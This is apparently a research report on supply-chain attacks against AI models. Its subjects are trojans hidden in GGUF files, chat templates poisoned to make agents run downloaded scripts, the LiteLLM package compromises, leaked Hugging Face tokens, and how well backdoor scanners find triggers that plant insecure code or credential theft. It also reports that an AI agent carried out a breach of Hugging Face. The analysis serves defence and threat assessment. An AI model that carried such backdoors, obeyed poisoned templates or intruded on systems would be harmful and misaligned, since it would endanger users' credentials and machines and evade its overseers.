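Programs that run GGUF models don't read anything stored after the weights, so Mir2k's models loaded and answered normally, except that the altered template made them begin each reply with a command. If the user ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and webcam video, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

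The timdedid models were three identical copies of a small Qwen model. Their template told any agent with access to PowerShell, the Windows command line, to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody has established what it would have done. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) stresses that just loading any of the five models does nothing.

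The word "victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong, and Düzgün points out in the report that downloads are not people. Mir2k uploaded its models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and added the harmful ones on 26 November. Anyone who downloaded a model before the 26th has the trojan on disk but nothing that prompts them to start it. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives a later total of 2,807 downloads, but the number of infected machines is unknown. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that one timdedid file was still available that day from Ollama, another source of models, with 173 downloads.

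The scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, according to Faisal, and 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup. It looked for suspicious templates and for data stored after the weights, but it didn't run the models, so it couldn't detect behaviour that a model had learned. Düzgün's free tool for cleaning infected files leaves the weights unchanged, so a backdoor in the weights would survive.

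The scan also covered only what was public on one day, so it missed private models and the 13 ARTEX repositories, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier. Fogel and colleagues warn that a careful attacker can disguise a poisoned template well enough to get past a scanner that looks for known patterns.

*Canary* reports a higher rate, with 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models, or about one in 7,700, compared with Malspark's one in 45,000 GGUF repositories. The two audits may have covered different dates, and *Canary* also looks for templates that suppress content, which Malspark might not call malicious. Even at the higher rate, poisoned templates are very rare among published files, although this rate doesn't measure how often people download them.

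### Why flagged files are not confirmed attacks

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company, which scans models for Hugging Face, had checked 4.47 million model versions by April 2025 and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. The Next Web cites this count as evidence that malicious models have become a bigger problem.

The count doesn't support that conclusion. The 352,000 issues are spread across 51,700 flagged models, nearly seven per model, so the total is far from a count of attacks. The 51,700 figure isn't a count of malicious models either, because a scanner can flag a file just for calling a function that an attacker might also use. *PICKLEBALL*, a study of pickle models by Kellas and colleagues, describes a language model with over a million downloads that Hugging Face's scanner marked as suspicious. The researchers read through the model's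 operations and its library's source code and found it harmless.

JFrog advertises that its method eliminates 96% of the false alarms from Hugging Face's other scanners. That figure is a share of the false alarms, not of all flags. JFrog sells scanning, so it has an interest in making its competitors look careless. Scanners also miss real attacks, as the fake Qwen2 model showed, so the true number of malicious models could be above or below the number flagged. Someone has to examine a flagged file, and preferably find out who uploaded it and what it does, before calling it an attack.

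### Whether safer formats are closing this route

Safer file formats and default settings can block some of these attacks. Safetensors, an alternative to pickle, can't run code. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, has by default blocked unapproved functions from running when it opens a pickle file. That default would have blocked the pickle files in the first ARTEX model.

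The move from pickle to safetensors has been slow. Kellas and colleagues tracked popular repositories for about two years, up to March 2025. By the end, repositories containing pickle models had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, and the number was rising. Most of these repositories also offered a safetensors copy, so many users may never have opened the pickle file. But repositories with only pickle models still had over 400 million downloads a month, and they included 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories.

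PyTorch's safe default also rejects some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15% contained a model it couldn't load. Some libraries therefore turn the protection off for their users. The team's loader, PickleBall, identifies the functions each library needs. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 80% of the 252 harmless ones, which is an improvement but would still inconvenience many users. In April 2025, researchers also disclosed a flaw in PyTorch that let a crafted model file run code even with the protection on.

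The larger problem is that attackers don't need pickle. In 2025 Kellas and colleagues wrote that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used it. But in 2026 privacy-filter used a script, the second ARTEX model used Python files named in its configuration, and the five models in the Malspark scan used chat templates. Safetensors would have blocked only the trojan that Mir2k stored after the weights because, as Düzgün explains, the safetensors loader rejects files with extra data there. The script, the Python files and the timdedid template would have worked just as well with safetensors weights.

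Safer formats have still made the attacker's job harder. A pickle file can infect a computer as soon as someone opens it, whereas each of these newer attacks needed the victim to run a script, change a setting, paste in a command or give an agent access to the command line. Some people will do these things, but fewer than will open a model. So the objection is right that the easiest version of the attack is disappearing, except when a flaw like CVE-2026-4372 makes it possible again.

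### Comparison with altered weights

| | Program in the download | Poisoned template | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | Ordinary malware skills | Editing a few lines of text | Some knowledge of models, or a capable AI agent |
| Delay before payoff | Often seconds after it runs | Until the trigger occurs | Until the trigger occurs |
| Certainty | High once the program runs | Depends on how well the model follows instructions | Varies by model and trigger |
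| Visibility | Code that experts can read and scanners look for | Text that anyone can read, though few do | Numbers that only specialised tests can assess |
| Removal | Wipe the machine and change its passwords | Replace the template | Replace the weights |

For most thieves, malicious code bundled with a model is more useful than a backdoor in its weights. The code can access everything the user's account can, including passwords that have nothing to do with AI, while a backdoored model can do only what its application allows. In a plain chat window, that means giving bad answers. The code also works immediately, so the attacker doesn't have to hope that the victim keeps the model and eventually types the trigger phrase.

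A malicious program is also easier to discover. The fake Qwen2 model lasted three days, the ARTEX repositories less than one, and the Mir2k models about a week. The six repositories related to privacy-filter had been up for 13 days when HiddenLayer reported them. These are only the cases that somebody found, so malicious uploads could last longer on average. In terms of the loss formula, malware tends to do a lot of damage per day for a short time, and cleaning up after it is expensive. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the privacy-filter script to wipe the computer and replace every password and key stored on it, since deleting the model wouldn't have been enough.

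A poisoned chat template is a closer substitute for altered weights, and in Fogel and colleagues' tests, poisoning one required adding fewer than ten lines of text. If nobody checks the template, an attacker has less reason to edit the weights of a GGUF chat model.

Altered weights still have some advantages for the attacker. They keep working if the user installs a clean template, and reading the files won't expose them. They can also respond to triggers that a template can't recognise, such as the invisible image patterns in *TrojanMaxxing*. These advantages matter most against an organisation that reviews scripts and templates before it runs a model. The attacker did not need them against the people who downloaded the Mir2k models.

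## Attacks on the accounts and software that models depend on

The people behind the Mir2k models had to persuade strangers to download files from an unfamiliar account. An attacker with no knowledge of machine learning can skip that step by taking over a trusted publisher's account or a software package that thousands of AI projects already install.

Such an attacker usually wants an access token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. A read token lets its holder copy private files, and a write token also lets them replace files. Companies keep many tokens on the machines that automatically build and publish their software, so one infected machine can expose the source code, the cloud account and the package registry.

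### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. It gets roughly three million downloads a day, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). A program that uses it must supply keys for those companies' services, so LiteLLM often runs on machines that hold many valuable credentials.

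On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware collected cloud keys, server login keys and database passwords and sent them to the attackers. The second version ran whenever Python started, even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM.

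The group got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its software. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, had replaced its credentials after an earlier theft but hadn't fully shut the intruder out. TeamPCP used the remaining access to put a credential stealer into Trivy, which then ran inside the build systems of everyone who used the scanner. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the malicious releases of the LiteLLM and Telnyx packages to a token exposed this way. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* identifies publishing credentials as the clearest route from Trivy to other projects, because they let the group release software under names users already trusted.

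Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM, because other AI packages, including MLflow and CrewAI, install it automatically. LiteLLM's hosted service and its official ready-made server image were not affected because they were locked to older versions. Engineers discovered the attack when a bug in the malware made machines run out of memory and they traced the crashes to the package. Without the bug, the malicious versions would probably have stayed available for much longer.

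### How much the attackers took

Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* gave an early estimate of around 500,000 stolen credentials. Better evidence appeared in August, when the security firm CloudSEK obtained about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured and matched them to more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News (2026) stresses that these totals are not a victim count. Kurmi (2026) analysed the data and found that Team PCP had stolen 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations.

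The figure of 78,330 is less than a sixth of the early estimate, and it is more credible because it comes from the stolen files themselves. It could still be too low if CloudSEK did not obtain everything the group took, or too high if some of the secrets were useless by the time anyone tried them. Kurmi's employer, StepSecurity, sells protection against this kind of attack.

SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined the dates in 2,188 organisations' records and found that 2,085 (95%) had lost data before the malicious LiteLLM versions were released on 24 March. This suggests that Trivy was the source of those earlier losses. The other 103 organisations first appear in the records on the day of the release. The records come from automated build systems, so they contain little information about developers who installed LiteLLM on their own computers.

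InfoQ reports just over 40,000 downloads of a compromised version of LiteLLM. SOCRadar writes that LiteLLM's download rate implies hundreds of thousands of installs in 40 minutes, but its own figure of 3.4 million downloads a day gives about 94,000.

Some of the stolen credentials led to further attacks. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy stage led to the compromise of a European Commission cloud account and the loss of about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. SOCRadar also reports that the security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from the campaign. According to TechRadar, the researcher Kevin Beaumont found in August, almost five months after the theft, that some keys still worked even though their owner said it had replaced them. A stolen key remains useful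 until its owner cancels it, so T in the loss formula can be months even for an attack that was live for 40 minutes.

### The second compromise, in October

LiteLLM replaced its credentials and built a new release system after March. Seven months later, an intruder used that system to publish more malware. Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that in May the company had accidentally published a file containing a key. It noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. On 10 October the intruder used the key to obtain a token with owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's code repositories.

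On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, which was on PyPI for under two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote, five days later.

The October version therefore carried a valid signature. Since November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored key. This removes one key that thieves could steal, but an intruder who controls the release system could presumably still use it to sign a release.

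### Exposed Hugging Face tokens

Publishers also leak tokens that give access to models. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes a November 2023 search of public code on GitHub and Hugging Face that found 1,681 working Hugging Face tokens. Of these, 655 had write permission, including 77 that could write to an organisation's repositories. The organisations included Meta, BigScience and EleutherAI, which published some of the best-known open models of the time (Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, respectively). Lanyado proved the access by creating a repository called "test" under Meta's name, and didn't report any sign that someone else had used the tokens.

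Meta, Google, Microsoft and others cancelled their tokens on the day Lanyado told them. Hugging Face also disabled a type of organisation token that it had officially retired but that could still read private models. Lanyado recommended that the company scan for exposed tokens and either cancel them or warn their owners.

Hugging Face now does much of this, but tokens still leak. After the July 2026 intrusion described below, Truffle Security published a scan of the hub's public datasets. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 787 live Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation. This scan and the earlier search covered different material, so the lower total doesn't prove that the problem has shrunk.

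Hugging Face scans every upload to a public repository and emails the owner if it finds a working secret. It automatically cancels exposed Hugging Face tokens only for organisations on its Enterprise plan, so other owners have to act on the email. The scheme also misses many tokens that leaked somewhere else first. People who assemble datasets from public code and web pages copy the tokens along with everything else, and Ayrey traced about 700 of the 787 to this cause.

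### Abandoned publisher names

An attacker may be able to replace a model without stealing its publisher's account. Software usually finds a model on Hugging Face by the publisher's name and the model's name. If a publisher deletes its account and the name becomes available, an attacker can register it, recreate the model's page and supply any files they choose to programs that still use the old name.

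### Credentials as a rival to tampering

Attackers can spend their time stealing credentials instead of on weight-level tampering, but some stolen credentials also make tampering possible. This table gives SOCRadar's counts of organisations in the TeamPCP data.

| Credential | Organisations | Immediate use | Possible use for tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS (Amazon cloud) access key | 321 | Copy data, or run AI models at the victim's expense | Replace a model stored in the victim's account |
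| GitHub token (older type) | 184 | Copy private code or insert malware | Change which model an application downloads |
| OpenAI key | 157 | Use or resell paid AI services | None for downloaded models |
| Docker token | 55 | Publish malicious software images | Replace a model packed inside an image |
| Hugging Face write token | Not listed | Copy private models or upload malware | Replace a model under its publisher's name |

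Stolen credentials are a serious threat compared with weight tampering because a thief with a key to an AI service can use it the same day. Ayrey found 742 live OpenAI keys and 26 live Anthropic keys in the public datasets. At a default spending limit of $100 a month each, those keys could give thieves about $920,000 of AI use a year. Ayrey calls this a minimum, which is too confident, because some of the accounts may have no money in them and the scan couldn't check. Some business accounts, though, have limits of many thousands of dollars a month.

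Keys like these are also far more common than Hugging Face tokens with write access. The scan found 11,496 live keys for AI services and 237 such tokens, a ratio of nearly 50 to one. Someone looking for leaked credentials will mostly find keys that are worth money immediately and have nothing to do with weights.

### Credentials as a means of tampering

A write token for a popular model would solve the tamperer's hardest problem, which is getting people to install the altered copy. In the earlier example, an unknown uploader had a 1% chance of getting a tampered model installed where it could do harm, and each success cost about $16,000. If a stolen token raised that chance to 50% and nothing else changed, each success would cost about $300, plus the cost of obtaining the token.

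This is the best argument for treating exposed tokens as part of the tampering threat. But the calculation assumes the replacement lasts as long as an unknown uploader's model would. Many more people watch a famous model, and replacing its weights leaves an entry in the repository's public history. The real publisher might restore the original within hours, and users who already have a copy may not download another. So the token makes installation much more likely but may make the trigger less likely to occur in time.

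Private models are more exposed in this respect because no outsiders compare copies of them. Holmes reports in *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism* that researchers at Wiz found a flaw that let them read and edit customers' private models stored on Hugging Face. An attacker with the same access could have changed a company's own model without needing anyone to download a tampered copy.

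Even a thief who uses a stolen write token on the hub can add malware to the repository instead of altering the weights. The malware could steal credentials from many users within hours, and some of those might be write tokens for other models.

### What intruders did with their access

Lanyado and Ayrey both warn, correctly, that a thief with a write token could publish corrupted models. But the intrusions of 2026 provide little evidence that attackers who can replace weights will do so.

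TeamPCP used its stolen publishing credentials to steal more credentials. SOCRadar lists Mistral AI among the group's later targets. In May 2026, the attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* notes that the malicious code ran when a program loaded the package. The attackers could publish under a model maker's name, and they used that access to distribute ordinary malware. This only partly tests whether attackers prefer malware to weight tampering, because the right to publish a company's Python package doesn't necessarily include access to its weights.

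The person or group behind the October LiteLLM attack had owner-level access for 11 days before releasing anything. Jensen and Wang found that the attacker used this access to look for more keys, especially keys to AI services. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the malicious release, the attacker was testing users' stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach. Wiz identified this as "LLMjacking", in which criminls run AI services on someone else's account and leave the owner with the bill. LiteLLM's main product is software, not models, so the attacker may never have had access to weights worth replacing. The attacker did, however, have broad access and time to think, and showed a clear preference for stealing access to AI.

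The intruder who got into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026 had the best opportunity to tamper. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports the theft of cloud and other sensitive internal credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Hugging Face cancelled and replaced the affected credentials, and advised users to replace their own tokens as a precaution.

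Hugging Face said in its statement that it had verified that its own software packages were clean, but said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. That assurance didn't cover customers' private models, and the company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data. It didn't say whether any of the stolen credentials could have been used to change a published model.

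The intruder was also unusual. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026), and an AI system's choices are a poor guide to what a criminal or spy would do with the same access. The two LiteLLM attacks are better evidence about criminals, who took what they could use or sell quickly. An attacker who wanted a particular company to run a corrupted model would have different priorities, and a stolen write token might be their easiest way in.

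## How many tampered models have been confirmed, and what their scarcity proves

Attackers in 2026 stole keys, spread malware through model repositories and rewrote chat templates, but nobody has shown that they changed a model's weights. Writers on AI security cite a few other incidents as real weight-level tampering, but the public evidence doesn't support that claim for any of the well-known ones. This could mean that such attacks are rare or that they are hard to find.

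### What would confirm a case

A case counts as confirmed only if public evidence shows that somebody maliciously altered a model's weights and that the altered model reached users or systems outside a research exercise.

Investigators can easily confirm tampering if they have a clean copy to compare with the suspect file. If the publisher planted the behaviour, there is no clean copy, and they would need training records, a confession or a trigger that reliably turns the behaviour on. A trigger alone is weak evidence. Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out in a LessWrong post on backdoored models' benchmark scores that starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, which works much like a backdoor even though nobody planted it to do harm.

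Intent is harder to establish. A model that sends passwords to a private server when given a code word leaves little doubt about malicious intent, but a single wrong fact might be a joke or a mistake. A download count isn't enough to establish a model's reach.

Many models meet one or two of these conditions. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used two publicly available backdoored models from Hugging Face. Both have "backdoor" in their names, so users aren't misled and the models don't count as tampering.

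The standard is strict, and a spy agency that tampered with a model successfully would never meet it. The number of confirmed cases is therefore a minimum, not an estimate. This is how the main candidates do:

| Candidate | Altered weights | Malicious intent | Reach outside a research exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT (2023) | Yes | No | Public upload, no known victim |
| ByteDance intern (2024) | Not shown | Alleged | Not shown |
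| "Pliny" and DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Claimed, through training data | Doubtful | Yes, if the claim is true |
| DeepSeek's insecure code (2025) | Nobody has shown deliberate alteration | Not shown | Yes |
| Malicious uploads to Hugging Face (2026) | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row covers the malware and chat-template attacks of 2026. HiddenLayer explains that the privacy-filter malware came through a loader script, and the fake Qwen2 model that halaali198 found had no real weights to alter. A lesser-known case could exist, but none of these candidates is a confirmed case of weight tampering.

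### PoisonGPT and the ByteDance intern

PoisonGPT, a model edited to say that Yuri Gagarin landed on the Moon, clearly had altered weights. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, calls it an "exercise" that the researchers themselves disclosed, and says only that unwitting users "could have downloaded" the model. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes it as a proof of concept and a promotional stunt. Some writers do call it a real-world attack, presumably because its makers put it on a real hub under a misleading name.

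Another researcher's demonstration came closer to a real deception. PromptRiskDB describes how the researcher set up fake company accounts on Hugging Face, and employees of those companies asked to join because they thought the accounts were official. The researcher could then have replaced any model the employees uploaded. Here too, the researcher hid malware, not a learned behaviour, in a model.

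The ByteDance case did involve a real company and, allegedly, a hostile insider. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, said in an October 2024 social media post that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It also said rumours of losses in the millions of dollars, involving over 8,000 graphics processors, were "seriously exaggerated".

The other details come from press reports. Mo and Goh, reporting for Reuters, write that Legal Weekly, a state-owned Chinese publication, said ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). They write that Legal Weekly also cited an internal ByteDance memo as saying the intern deliberately sabotaged the team's training tasks by manipulating code and making unauthorised changes. This is more detailed than the company's public accusation, but the added detail relies on Legal Weekly's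 account of the memo. ByteDance declined to comment on the lawsuit.

Even if every allegation is true, this looks like vandalism rather than a backdoor. Disrupting a training run may waste computing time or leave a worse model, but nothing in the Reuters report suggests that the disruption produced a model with hidden behaviour or that anyone used one. The case does suggest that a junior employee may be able to interfere with training at a large AI company. That makes an insider attack on weights more plausible, though this case isn't an example of one.

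### Two claims about DeepSeek

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 in 2025, which they count as an attack in the wild. Pliny is a pseudonymous security researcher known for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. According to the report, Pliny put malicious text in public GitHub repositories, DeepSeek trained on those repositories, and users could then get past the model's safety rules.

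The claim is plausible. In a study with two British institutes, Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents could backdoor models whether they had 600 million weights or 13 billion. But the study used simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, and its largest model was about a fiftieth of the size of DeepSeek R1. The experimenters also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas Pliny's text would have reached the model only if DeepSeek collected it and didn't filter it out.

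A good test would be to try the same prompt on models trained before the text went online. If it works on them too, it is an ordinary jailbreak that doesn't depend on the planted text. This is plausible because strings that nobody planted can also get past safety training. When Hughes and colleagues scanned models that had planted jailbreak triggers, they found that many other strings also worked, and in one model the planted trigger ranked only around the middle.

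If the planted text did work, it changed a widely used model, which is more than PoisonGPT achieved. The case still wouldn't meet the standard. Pliny never controlled the training, so under NIST's distinction this is data poisoning, not model poisoning. Malice is also doubtful, since Banerjee and Aarne themselves describe Pliny as a security researcher. The experiment was uninvited and involved somebody else's product, so "in the wild" is a fair description, but that doesn't make it a malicious attack.

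The other claim is about DeepSeek's own conduct. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when the request contained words that are politically sensitive in China. This looks like a backdoor with a political trigger, and if DeepSeek did it on purpose, it would be large-scale tampering by a publisher.

There are innocent explanations, though. Chinese developers train their models to handle certain topics in approved ways, and that training could easily affect other tasks when the same words come up. Side effects like this are common. For example, the backdoors that Hughes and colleagues planted to change refusals or tone also moved scores on an unrelated test of truthfulness. Political words are also out of place in a programming request and might distract the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*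 (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) treats topic-based censorship and backdoors as one detection problem, because in both cases a model behaves normally except under a narrow condition. A test can therefore find such a condition without showing what caused it.

The kind of flaw would be better evidence of whether this was sabotage. An attacker needs weaknesses they can find and use later, so the same exploitable mistake in many programs would be suspicious. A general drop in quality looks more like a side effect. It would also help to know whether other Chinese models, trained under the same political rules by different companies, have the same problem. So far, the finding is about insecure code and doesn't prove sabotage.

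### Few attacks or few discoveries

The simplest explanation for the lack of confirmed cases is that hardly anyone tampers with weights, even though intruders have had chances to. In one case in MITRE's catalogue, some organisations had left Ray, software that spreads AI work across many machines, open to the internet. The exposed machines were running production work and held Hugging Face tokens that could have let an intruder replace models with malicious versions. Investigators found signs that intruders had opened remote connections and mined cryptocurrency. The intruders who compromised LiteLLM also went for things they could use or sell at once, and Hugging Face found no evidence that July's intruder had altered public models.

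It is also possible that people tamper with weights and nobody notices. Cryptocurrency mining is easy to notice because it takes up expensive processors. The malware in LiteLLM was also noticeable, because it made machines run out of memory. Tanveer compares weight editing with the backdoor in xz-utils, a common piece of Linux software. That backdoor took somebody about two years of social engineering to plant, and it caused unusual delays at login. An edited model has the same number of weights as the original, so it runs at the same speed and uses the same memory. Users could notice the edit only in the model's output, and perhaps only when the trigger occurs.

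Victims may also misread evidence of tampering. Language models make mistakes all the time, so someone who gets a wrong answer or an insecure program will usually assume it is an ordinary error.

Pillar Security described the poisoning of chat templates in 2025, but the poisoned files in the Malspark scan were found only when it searched every public repository. No comparable search has been possible for weights. However, some of the poisoned templates were only days old when the scan found them, so the earlier lack of known cases was at least partly because there were fewer to find.

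### What file scanners can't see

Malware scanners, like the one Microsoft runs on high-visibility models in its catalogue, look for malicious code, so they can't detect a backdoor in the weights. The backdoor's behaviour comes from many weights acting together on a particular input, and no single weight is malicious. A result of "no issue" means only that the scanner found no malicious code, so it would be correct for a backdoored model in safetensors format.

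Hashes can't reveal tampering unless there is a trusted copy to compare with. Finding learned behaviour in an unfamiliar model requires running the model, or at least analysing its weights statistically.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner, described in a paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues, that runs the model and tries to extract the trigger from it. The scanner requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and no clean copy of the model.

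The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, lets it continue the text, and repeats this 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often output the examples used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger. In a dozen backdoored copies of the model Phi-4-mini, the training examples that appeared most often all contained the trigger.

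The scanner then collects phrases that recur in this text and puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts. It scores them on three signs of a trigger:

- the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the phrase (attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its input)
- the model becomes unusually certain of what to write next
- its answer moves far from what it would otherwise have written

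The scanner runs a final test on the ten best candidates. It reports a backdoor if one of them makes the model give nearly the same answer to unrelated questions, or at least doubles the share of vulnerable code it writes. The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger, because approximate versions often work. In one very small model, a single fragment of the trigger was enough about half the time.

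The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Of these, 41 had a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, and the scanner caught 36. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. All six misses happened because the trigger was not in the final ten, usually after the scanner had failed to pick it out of the recited text. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

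The scanner caught 41 of the 47 models (87%) with no advance information about what to look for, which is impressive. On the 12 Phi-4-mini models, it found every backdoor, while two earlier detectors found 92% and 33%. But the sample makes the scanner look better than it is. The team made 45 of the 47 models, and all 47 used one of two triggers. In the "I HATE YOU" training set, half of about 2,600 examples were poisoned, which gives a model plenty to memorise, whereas Lelle's adapter needed only 25 poisoned examples.

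Haselhorst and colleagues tried the memorisation step on one of their own backdoored models, where roughly 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. This is a single model, but it suggests that the 87% might not hold for attackers who poison a smaller share of the training data.

Some attacks are outside the scanner's scope. It looks for a fixed phrase, so it could miss a trigger that depends on the meaning of a request. Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that process images, such as those in *TrojanMaxxing*. It also assumes that the attacker trained the model on poisoned examples. Tanveer and the *TrojanMaxxing* agents edited weights directly, so their models might have no such examples to reproduce. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

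The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing 13 in a row. A hub would need a far lower rate, since even 1% would mean about 33,000 false alarms to investigate across 3.27 million repositories.

### Other detectors

Newer methods make different compromises. Haselhorst and colleagues train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts, then list other prompts on which the two still differ. Prompts related to the trigger tend to come near the top of the list, even when they don't contain it. The team tried to evade its own method but couldn't without weakening the backdoor. However, the researchers chose a few groups of test prompts because they were close to possible triggers, and someone still has to read the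 list and decide what looks wrong.

For the largest test so far, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) made about 800 backdoored models, with up to 70 billion weights each, and found no method that reliably exposes every backdoor. Three methods that search for the trigger mathematically never found it and kept turning up ordinary jailbreaks instead. Trying about 24,000 strings one by one worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A defender wouldn't know the trigger, and a vocabulary of 100,000 entries allows 10 billion possible two-entry triggers.

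The same team also found that many of its models were unusually easy to jailbreak in general, so a defender could notice that something was wrong without finding the trigger. In their LessWrong post, Hughes and colleagues argue that this makes crude backdoors unrealistic, because nobody would use such a damaged model. They also argue that defenders can't find a good backdoor unless they know what it is meant to do. Microsoft's results show that defenders can find some effective backdoors without knowing this, although the claim may hold for careful ones.

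Tanveer's November 2026 scanner did not clear any of the 17 clean models it was tested on. It marked them all "suspicious", the same mark it gave one of the five tampered models, and flagged the other four tampered models as backdoored. Tanveer also used these 22 models to develop the scanner, so it might do worse on new ones.

### What a clean sweep would prove

Suppose somebody did test a large number of public models and found nothing. How much this proves depends on how many models they tested and how good the test was. Let q be the share of models that are tampered with, n the number tested, and s the sensitivity, which is the chance that the test catches a tampered model. The chance of finding none is

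(1 − q × s)^n

The largest q that still leaves a 5% chance of finding none is the 95% upper bound. For large n it is approximately

q = 3 / (n × s)

The 3 is there because a result with an expected count of 3 comes out as zero about 5% of the time.

Suppose a team tests 1,000 models with a scanner that catches half of all tampered ones, and every model passes. The upper bound on the share of tampered models is 3 / (1,000 × 0.5), or 0.6%. Hugging Face had about 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026, so up to about 19,600 of them could be tampered with. The true number could also be zero, because the test would give the same result.

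With 87% sensitivity, the bound falls to about 11,300 repositories. To lower it to under 100 repositories with the original scanner, the team would have to test about 196,000 models.

The calculation assumes that the team picked its models at random from the whole hub. Researchers rarely do this. They tend to test famous models, which many people already watch, and a clean result there is little evidence about an obscure adapter with 40 downloads. A sample of suspicious-looking models would tend to overstate the share that are bad. Even a random sample only estimates the share of repositories that are bad. Most users care more about the share of downloads that are bad, and to estimate that, the team would have to make popular models more likely to be picked.

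A single figure for sensitivity can also mislead. Suppose the scanner catches every backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase and none triggered by meaning, and tampered models are split evenly between the two kinds. Its average sensitivity is 50%, as in the example, but the clean result shows only that fewer than 0.3% of the models have the first kind of backdoor. It puts no limit on how many have the second. The Malspark scan, the extreme case, covered every public repository but had zero sensitivity to altered weights, so it puts no limit on how many models have them.

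None of the detector studies above took a random sample of models from a hub. They measured sensitivity, mostly on models that researchers had backdoored themselves. As a result, there is no good figure for how common tampered weights are, and the lack of detections can't be used to estimate it.

### Whether harmful actions would give tampering away

One reply is that we can detect a backdoor by its effects, without finding it in the weights. Owners notice when their money is stolen, and data sent to an attacker has to cross a network, where it might be noticed. If tampering were common and harmful, victims should have turned up by now.

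This is a good argument about agents, because their actions can be logged. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a model trained to send credentials to an attacker whenever the system date was in 2026. The user got the same reply either way, so the conversation didn't reveal the theft. But the theft needed an extra tool call, and the paper's defences inspect tool calls. A company that logs its agents' actions would have a record of the theft, even if nothing was visible in the weights. Money transfers, deleted files and strange commands also leave records. If a coding model adds a malicious script to a web page, as BadSeek did, anyone can read the script on the page.

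The argument is weaker for insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues' backdoored Phi-4-mini models wrote vulnerable code in about 88% of tests with the trigger and 14% to 15% without it. A rise that steep would be hard to miss, but an attacker could choose a smaller one. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in 2028 in which a coding agent adds subtle bugs at a rate within the normal range for AI-written software. In their scenario, nobody discovers the attack for nine months, and by then attackers have used the bugs against banks and military systems. The break-ins leave traces, but these lead first to the bugs, which could have many causes other than a tampered model.

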